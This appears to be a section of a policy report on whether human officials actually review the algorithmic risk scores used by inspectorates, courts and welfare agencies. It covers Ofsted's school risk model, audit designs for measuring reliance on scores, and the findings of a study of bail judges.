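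Giving the official authority makes no difference when β = 1, because she is then as happy with the system's choice as with her own. For example, if an inspector doesn't mind which restaurants she visits, the right to choose won't make her study the list.

A better system can produce worse decisions. Suppose β = 1, the official has authority, and the organisation gets 1 from its own best option and 0.9 from the official's. Its expected result is 0.9e + (1 − e)E, where e is her effort. With a system at E = 0.2, her effort is 0.8 and the result is 0.76. If the system improves to E = 0.4, her effort drops to 0.6 and the result to 0.70, because the organisation loses more from her reduced effort than it gains from the better system.

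Athey and colleagues conclude that an organisation may sometimes prefer a less reliable system, or even a biased one, so that people keep putting in effort. A public regulator could hardly defend choosing such a tool. Asking officers for their own view before they see the score might help keep them engaged without making the score worse.

Athey and colleagues make a theoretical argument and do not test it on real officials. It leaves out workload and fear of blame, both of which probably matter to inspectors. It also assumes that effort helps officials learn the truth. Boston's inspectors had full authority, but their rules of thumb often led them to cleaner restaurants than the ones the algorithms picked. Working harder would have helped them only if it had made them question those rules.

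### Keeping the score from the visiting inspector

A desk review can correct the choice of site, but an inspector who knows the score may still arrive expecting to find problems. Ofsted, the schools inspectorate in England, used both a review by senior staff and a rule against telling visiting inspectors the result.

Ofsted's *Risk assessment methodology for good state-funded schools*, last updated in July 2023, explains how the process worked. In the first stage, a machine learning model estimated the probability that a school rated good would fall below good at its next inspection. It used exam results, workforce data, complaints, parents' answers to a questionnaire and other information. In the second stage, senior inspectors in each region settled the selection after considering further information, including formal warning notices, recent inspections and signs that a school might be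 manipulating its results, such as unusually high numbers of pupils joining or leaving.

The process helped decide whether a good school got a graded inspection, which produced new grades, or an ungraded one, which checked whether it had maintained its standards. A wrongly high score led to a more thorough inspection than necessary, while a wrongly low one could leave a declining school without new grades for longer. Inspectors who saw signs of decline during an ungraded inspection could still call for a graded one within one to two years.

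The second stage gave senior inspectors information that the model lacked, but complaints appeared in both stages, so a senior inspector could have counted the same complaint twice. She could still have learned something by reading the complaint, since its text contains more information than the fact that someone complained.

Her knowledge was especially useful when the data were old. Ofsted explained in an earlier edition of the methodology that 2018/19 was the latest full year of data because the pandemic had interrupted routine inspections. The model could not have learned from those data how schools had coped with the pandemic.

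Ofsted also stated that inspectors had no access to the risk assessments when they inspected schools. It said the same about inspections of colleges and training providers in *Risk assessment methodology for further education and skills providers* (2019). A regulator can easily do this by changing who may open a file, and it then doesn't have to rely on inspectors to ignore a number they have seen.

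Inspectors could still guess a school's risk score. When a good school was due a graded inspection, its head and the inspector might both have suspected that the score was high. Ofsted tried to discourage this inference by explaining in its *School inspection handbook* that a graded inspection did not mean there were significant concerns. Inspectors also normally read the complaints about a school while preparing for a visit, so they saw some of the model's data even though they did not see the score.

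Inspectors should still receive some information before a visit, because a warning can make the visit safer or more useful. If a worker has reported a missing blade guard, for example, the person who prepares the inspector's file can include the complaint and leave out the workshop's risk score, which she doesn't need. A small office may struggle to do this if the officer who reviews the list also makes the visits.

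### Whether Ofsted's reviewers changed anything

Tes reported that when Ofsted's use of machine learning alarmed teachers, Sean Harford, an Ofsted director, replied that senior inspectors would "thoroughly review" the selection. In its AI policy, Ofsted (2024) promised to empower staff to "correct and overrule AI suggestions". *School inspections*, Ofsted's guide for parents, sounds less flexible. It says some schools will "automatically" get a graded inspection if the risk assessment process indicates that they may have deteriorated significantly.

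These statements can all be true, since the risk assessment process included the senior inspectors' review. But Ofsted's methodology does not report how often that review changed the model's selection, so a reader cannot tell whether senior inspectors altered one choice in five or one in 500.

The process seems to have ended with the changes to school inspection between 2024 and 2026. In September 2024, Ofsted stopped giving schools an overall grade. The model was trained to predict whether a school would fall below "good", and new inspections no longer produced that outcome. For a time, Ofsted still used risk assessment to choose between graded and ungraded inspections for schools with older grades.

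Ofsted then removed that choice. Its September 2025 consultation response listed a plan to end ungraded inspections of state-funded schools, and Whittaker's *Ofsted report cards* reported that the plan was going ahead. Under the *Inspection information for state-funded schools* that Ofsted has applied since 7 September 2026, schools get a full inspection about every four years unless they are in a monitoring programme. Some schools with weaker past results are due after around two and a half years, and Ofsted can inspect any school early if it has concerns. The November 2025 rules already included the four-year cycle.

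Ofsted has withdrawn the risk methodology as out of date, and its current description of when it inspects schools does not mention a model. Ofsted might still use one internally to choose dates within the cycle, but the decision that the old model informed no longer exists, so nobody has to check whether the score alone determines it. The drawback is that Ofsted has to fully inspect every school, including those for which an ungraded visit would have been enough.

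### Logging and withdrawing access

Most of these measures depend on officers cooperating, but a scoring tool can automatically record who opened a score, whether they opened the complaint file before or after it, and what they decided. An agency that hosts the tool can keep these logs for every council, even though it doesn't employ the officers.

Logging is cheap to run once it is part of the software, but officers may reasonably object if managers use it to monitor how fast they work. Logging also encourages officers to open files just to leave a trace. If an officer had a complaint open for four seconds, that suggests she didn't read it, but four minutes doesn't prove that she did. The tests in "Checking from the records whether the score decided" therefore compare logs with the decisions that followed.

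Downloads make logs much less useful. The agency can disable downloads, but councils may need the data for their own scheduling software, and officers can still copy scores by hand. The agency could instead allow a file that contains only the next month's visits, with the date and the limit printed on every page. An old copy would then be less useful and easier to recognise.

An agency's most severe option is to withdraw a council's access to the tool. The agency can include this in the terms a council accepts before getting the tool, for instance by stating that it will suspend access if the council fails to send its decision records each quarter. This gives the agency some power over officers who do not work for it, though much less than a court has under the Detroit settlement.

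The threat of suspension may not be credible. An agency that has paid for a tool wants councils to use it, and suspending the largest users would make the project look like a failure. The councils that skip reviews may also be those with the fewest officers, and if the score is useful, customers there could lose the benefit of earlier inspections. Officers might also keep using their old downloads.

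Smaller penalties are easier to use, so the agency could first switch off downloads for a council that breaks the terms, then hide the scores for any decision the council has failed to explain, and suspend access only if nothing changes. It also needs to give the council another way to choose the order of its visits in the meantime, such as by deadline.

### Whether human oversight makes bad tools acceptable

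In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules of this kind can do harm even when regulators mean well. Of the 41 policies he examined, some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and others required meaningful human involvement.

Green argues that people generally cannot do what these policies expect of them. Research shows that they often accept bad advice and reject good advice, and that explanations do not reliably help. He then argues that if oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives a false sense of security and makes it easier to adopt a flawed tool. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the official who approved the result instead of the people who built the tool or chose to use it.

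A ban on using a score in isolation can lead a council to accept a model it has doubts about, such as one that uses residents' country of birth, because an officer will look at every case, even if she cannot see what country of birth contributed to the score. The Dutch officials could not see what nationality contributed either.

Green proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. They would have to show that it is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

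Wisconsin's desk review is evidence against the claim that people can never correct algorithms. It raised the share of detections that were really manure from 12% to 52%, assuming that the rejected ones were false. But it also fits Green's proposal, because the department tested the review in a trial before deciding whether to adopt the tool. The reviewers also had a second image to check, which most people reviewing a predictive score do not have.

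Another reply is that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list others, including treating people with dignity and making someone responsible for the result. The owner of the noodle bar may want an officer to read her letter about the market pitch even if this does not make the council's choices more accurate on average. This is a good reason to keep an officer involved, but it does not make the prediction more reliable.

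An agency that follows Green's approach and demands evidence for a score should also demand similar evidence for its existing method. If it rejects the score, inspectors go back to choosing sites themselves, and few regulators have ever had to prove that this works. The Boston study suggests that it can work worse than a simple average of past violations.

Full public approval would also be slow and expensive for minor uses. An office that had to wait a year for permission to sort its visits might use an unofficial spreadsheet instead, which would be harder to examine. The amount of evidence required should therefore depend on the decision the score informs.

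A regulator can apply Green's argument by asking whether it would still use the score if officers never changed a result. It may well do so if the score only sets the order of visits, but probably not if a low score leaves a workshop unvisited for another year. In that second case, the regulator is relying on its reviewers to catch dangerous errors, and it should test whether they can, for example by inspecting a random sample of the workshops they agreed to postpone.

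## Checking from the records whether the score decided

Inspecting a sample of postponed workshops would show a regulator whether its officers catch dangerous errors, but not how much they relied on the score, which is what a sole-reliance ban limits. An auditor, such as a manager from another team or someone from an outside body, can estimate this reliance by comparing what officers would have done without the score with what they did after seeing it. The auditor can then check whether officers made better or worse choices when they departed from the score.

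Officers have to record their judgments at the time they make them. If an auditor asks an officer in October what she thought of a bakery in June, before she saw its score, she will probably remember her initial view as matching her final decision.

### What to log

The table uses an invented bakery that a model has ranked 131st of 400 businesses waiting for a first inspection.

| What to log | Example | What the auditor uses it for |
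|---|---|---|
| Score, model version and screen display | 131st of 400, version 3, no reasons shown | Separating periods with different models or displays |
| Officer's priority before she sees the score | Visit this quarter | Estimating what she would have done without it |
| Other evidence, with source and date | Complaint about mice, 6 May | Checking that it was new to the model |
| Final decision, with name and time | Wait until next quarter | Comparing it with her first view and the score |
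| Reason | Owner sent pest control report, 11 May | Checking it against other records |
| How the business got its visit | Score, officer's choice or random draw | Comparing results between the three routes |
| Inspection result and inspector | Rated 4 in September by a colleague | Finding out who was right |

The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK data protection regulator's audit guidance, asks organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reasons. An auditor also needs the cases in which the reviewer agreed. Twelve overrides could come from 15 cases or from 300, and an auditor can't tell which from a log of overrides alone. Elsewhere, the guidance covers this by asking for a log of reviewers' decisions and what they considered.

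The log should include what the screen displayed, because a recommendation can affect a decision separately from the prediction behind it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, by Albright, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Recommendations to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. If a council changes the displayed text from "131st" to "low priority", officers may start to follow the score more closely even though the model is the same.

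### Why agreement alone proves nothing

Suppose the council has 400 businesses waiting and makes 100 visits this quarter, 96 of them to businesses in the score's top 100. Officers choosing at random would have picked about 25 of those businesses, so the match is not a coincidence. But the officers may have read all 400 files and made nearly the same choices without the score, because the complaints and business types that worried them also raised the score. Or they may have sorted the list by score and booked visits from the top, or read the files, disagreed with the score and followed it anyway.

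The four exceptions don't show whether the score decided the visits either. If four businesses in the top 100 had closed and the council visited the next four on the list, the score determined every visit. If an officer moved four businesses up the list because of complaints, the officer used judgement in at least four cases.

Data Protection Report (2019), a legal blog, describes an early ICO position that organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output. Frequent agreement is therefore a reason to check for evidence of that assessment.

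If a council has kept only its final list, an auditor has no other records to check. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), proposes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and treat the system as if it were operating by itself. The paper does not offer this as a legal interpretation, but an auditor could sensibly use the same presumption until the council produces better records.

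### Asking officers before they see the score

In the next quarter, the council again has 400 businesses waiting and 100 visits to make. A computer draws 200 of them at random. Officers read the files for these 200 without seeing the scores and mark the 50 they would visit, the same proportion as the council can visit overall. The tool then shows the scores, and the council chooses the 100 businesses it will visit.

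Suppose 50 of the 200 are in the score's top 100. Officers had marked 20 of these for a visit and left out the other 30. They had also marked 30 businesses that the score ranked lower, which makes 60 disagreements in total. The other 140 cases are no use for this test, because the officer and the score pointed to the same decision.

| Disagreements in which the final decision followed the score | Share | 95% interval | What it suggests |
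|---|---|---|---|
| 57 of 60 | 95% | 86% to 98% | The score decided |
| 30 of 60 | 50% | 38% to 62% | Officers weighed the score |
| 3 of 60 | 5% | 2% to 14% | Officers ignored the score |

A result of 57 means that the officers' own reading hardly ever affected the outcome, which is the hardest of the three kinds of isolation to see in a single file. The officers were not necessarily wrong to defer to the model, since it may be better than they are at finding failures. A result of 3 would be an extreme version of what happened in Boston.

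When the result is in the middle, the auditor should also calculate it separately for each officer and for high, middling and low scores. Two officers might have 30 disagreements each, with one following the score in 29 and the other in one. Together they followed it in half the cases, but neither weighed it much. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded middling scores but paid attention to very high and very low ones. Inspectors who did the same could have an average near half while letting the score decide the cases with the highest and lowest scores.

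The auditor should also compare the test with the previous quarter, when 96 of the 100 visits went to the score's top 100. If officers had privately disagreed with the score as often then as in the test, they must have deferred to it nearly every time. A result of 30 in the test would therefore mean either that officers had disagreed less before or that they behaved differently once they knew someone was checking. Repeating the test over several quarters makes the second explanation less likely.

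Reading 200 files at the earlier figure of 15 minutes each takes 50 hours, as long as ten inspections. Officers who already read the files before deciding would need much less extra time, since they would only have to record a view first.

Officers can also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the score, such as a complaint that arrives after their first reading. To allow for this, the council can hide the scores for a random half of the sample until the list is final. Suppose the officers' first reading disagrees with the score in 30 cases in each half. If the final decision matches the score in 28 of the 30 cases where officers saw it, but only 4 of the 30 where they didn't, seeing the score probably accounts for most of the difference.

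Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report a randomised evaluation of this kind in child protection. It covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later referrals for maltreatment also fell. These average effects show that the score changed decisions and apparently improved them, but not whether it decided any particular case, so the supervisors' initial views would still be worth recording.

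### Testing the overrides

An auditor who knows that officers sometimes override the score still has to find out whether doing so helps. With four overrides a quarter, the council in the example would need ten quarters to collect 40. Ten similar councils using the same model and overriding it at the same rate could pool their results and reach 40 in one quarter. Each override takes a visit away from a business in the score's top 100. The council would record which business lost its place, and inspectors would visit it a few weeks later as a check.

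Four of the 40 businesses that officers moved up fail (10%), as do eight of the 40 they displaced (20%). These numbers are too small to conclude that overrides halve the number of failures found. If both groups had the same underlying failure rate, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time (p ≈ 0.35 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 6 percentage points in the officers' favour to about 26 in the score's favour.

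If the true rates were 10% and 20%, the councils would need about 200 visits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 40 overrides a quarter, that would take five quarters. If the true rates were 10% and 15%, they would need about 690 visits in each group. That would take more than four years, and the model would probably have changed by then.

Before the councils have a statistical answer, an auditor can read the files of the eight displaced businesses that failed. If six contain a complaint that the officer did not open, the councils have found a fault they can correct now. If the files contain no warning, a more careful officer would probably have made the same choice.

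Without the check visits, an auditor would have only the four failures in 40. Comparing these with the failure rate for all visits made on the score's recommendation would be unfair to the officers, because an override normally displaces a business near the bottom of the top 100, where failures are less common than at the top. Nobody normally learns what a visit to the displaced business would have found, which is another form of the selective labels problem.

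The check visits also have to be comparable. A kitchen can change in three months, so inspectors should visit both groups at about the same time. Inspectors should not know which group a business belongs to, and an officer should not inspect the businesses she moved up, because she has a reason to find fault with them. The councils should also count serious failures separately, because an officer may move a kitchen up because of the harm it could do, as in the earlier care home example.

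### What a study of bail judges found

Courts have the same problem, and one large study measured overrides without check visits. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) examines bail decisions in a large city in the US mid-Atlantic region, where judges decide whether a defendant goes home or stays in jail until trial. A risk tool gives them a score and recommends release or detention. By law, the judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

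The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges overrode the tool in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, even if she is good at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

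difference = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

A positive difference means the judge chose worse than the algorithm would have. If a judge followed the algorithm's ranking and departed from its recommendations only to release more or fewer people, the difference would be zero.

The algorithm's misconduct rate is difficult to calculate because it would have released some people whom judges detained, and nobody knows what they would have done. The researchers estimated the rate by comparing judges. The court assigns defendants arrested at the same time and place to judges more or less at random, so the judges see similar people, but they release different shares of them. For the defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, who made up just over 80% of all cases, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among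 those released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

The line reached 13.8%, the researchers' estimate of the misconduct rate if judges had released everyone in the group. If a judge released the same share of all defendants and had a misconduct rate of 17%, that rate would be 3.2 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. They repeated this for other score thresholds to match the judges' different release rates.

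Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and that the other 10% did better. Overall, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by picking defendants at random, though this estimate is rough, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The researchers report the same 90% and 10% in the version of the article for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

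The better and worse judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so an auditor who only counted overrides could not have told them apart. The better judges seem to have made good use of information the algorithm lacked. The worse ones reacted more to irrelevant events. After hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk people.

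### How far this carries over to inspectors

The 90% figure should not be used to predict how many inspectors would do worse than a score, because the study measures how well bail judges meet a single legal objective. An inspector may have to consider how badly people could be hurt, how long a business has waited and whether a warning would help. Angelova and colleagues note that officials with several permitted objectives, such as judges at sentencing, are much harder to assess in this way, because a choice that looks like a mistake may serve another goal.

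The method also needs random assignment, which many inspectorates lack. If each inspector covers her own neighbourhood, as in Boston, a difference between two inspectors may just reflect differences between their restaurants. Without random assignment, and assuming only that either none or all of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A regulator could assign files for desk review at random, even if inspectors keep their own areas for visits.

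The study had about 610 cases per judge. An officer who makes four overrides a quarter would take about 38 years to reach that number, which is too long for an auditor to judge her skill this way. An inspectorate should therefore assess groups of officers or kinds of override, such as those based on complaints.

Inspectorates can check an officer's decision more easily than courts can check a judge's. A council can visit a restaurant that an officer moved down the list, whereas a court cannot release a defendant it considers dangerous just to learn whether the judge was right. These check visits give an observed result, so the council does not need the researchers' line to estimate it. Where inspectors visit few of the top-scored restaurants, as in Boston, the visits also avoid a long extrapolation.

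### Signs of empty review

Both tests take months, but an auditor can spend a day or two looking for signs that officers are only completing the paperwork. Suppose an officer closes 300 files in 90 minutes, or 18 seconds each, and enters "no concerns, low priority" in 240 of them. The officer may have read the files the day before, which the auditor can check in the access log. Low-risk businesses may also deserve the same short reason. To check this, the auditor can remove the names from ten reasons and ask a colleague to match them to the files. If the colleague can't, the reasons contain nothing specific to the businesses.

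She should calculate the time spent on high-scoring and low-scoring businesses separately, because an overall average would hide any difference between them. *Meaningful human involvement*, an ICO chapter on automated recruitment, describes a fictional manager who has been trained to review every candidate. He reads the applications that the tool marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated.

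Evidence that only repeats the model's inputs, such as "late-opening takeaway in an area with low ratings", takes more work to find because the auditor has to compare each entry with the list of inputs. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the Dutch authority's 2025 guidance requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. If 41 of 50 entries cite only inputs, those 41 reviews could have corrected a wrong input, such as a café listed as a supermarket, but they gave the officer no other reason to depart from the score.

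Reasons for overriding a score can also be empty. The caseworkers in the transcripts often said they disagreed with a score because the algorithm put too much weight on historical data or particular risk factors. That may be true, but an officer could write it in almost any file. An auditor should look for a fact about the business that explains why its history is misleading, such as a change of owner.

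An auditor can test reviewers more directly by planting errors. The EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI tool. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. The ICO's audit guidance lists a similar exercise, called "mystery shopping", as one option.

In the council's version, the auditor might give 20 businesses with recent complaints a falsely low score and count how many the officers move up the list. She would restore the real scores before the list became final, so that no visit was delayed. If officers move up two of the 20, the detection rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 30%. She also has to know how often they move up other businesses with similar complaints whose low scores are real, because an officer who moves up every business with a complaint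 would catch all 20 errors without noticing anything wrong with the scores.

Planted errors can damage trust, so managers should tell officers beforehand that such tests happen and should not use the results to discipline individuals. Officers may also miss errors because of their workload. The ICO tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, and an officer with 300 files to close in a day has little choice but to skim.

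### Public audits in 2025 and 2026

Public bodies have started to examine human review of scores, but few seem to have tested how often it changes a result. The ICO came closest in its recruitment report, which it published on 31 March 2026 after engaging with over 30 employers, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. Most employers told the ICO that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores and selected the candidates. The evidence indicated that these employers were in practice making solely automated decisions. The ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to read low-scoring candidates' answers. The report's chapter on human involvement doesn't count the affected decisions, so a regulator can't use the findings to estimate how common the problem is.

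The employers may well have believed what they said, and people at Dutch public bodies hold similar beliefs. Nearly all of those interviewed for *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* assumed that people were involved in decisions, though one acknowledged that this can mean only that an official initials the computer's decision. Many also thought that selection by a score did not affect how staff then handled the case. The researchers did not check either claim against practice.

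One of the Dutch bodies adds randomly chosen files to those its tool has selected, because staff who see only offenders may come to expect an offence in every file. This practice would also help an auditor check the second claim. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does something similar with suspected benefit fraud, according to *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* by Foxglove, a group that had wanted to challenge the tool in court. Caseworkers receive a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases and do not see the scores. If they find more fraud among the high-risk cases, it cannot be because they knew the scores.

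In *Management of Centrelink automated decision-making*, Australia's national audit office (ANAO) plans to examine whether automated decisions on welfare payments have suitable quality checks.

The largest test under way is at the Dutch tax authority, which plans to check all its automated selection tools against the law. Its officials had reviewed childcare benefit applications without knowing why the model selected them. The tax authority aims to finish testing the tools with the greatest potential risk to citizens and small businesses by 31 December 2026, and to correct any faults afterwards. *Bijlage 1 bij Brief Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak selectie-instrumenten*, an assessment of the plan by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), requires the tests to show whether a person intervenes, whether that intervention is meaningful, and that selection has no significant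 consequences for anyone before then.

The two authorities did not fully agree on what "meaningful" means. The tax authority's definition relied heavily on whether a reviewer can tell if the tool was right to select a case. The data protection authority also sets conditions much like those in the ICO's draft guidance, such as understanding broadly how the tool works and being able to change the outcome. These conditions mostly concern what a reviewer can do, so a tool could meet them even if no reviewer had ever changed a result. To detect that, testers would also need to compare the reviewers' decisions with the tool's selections.
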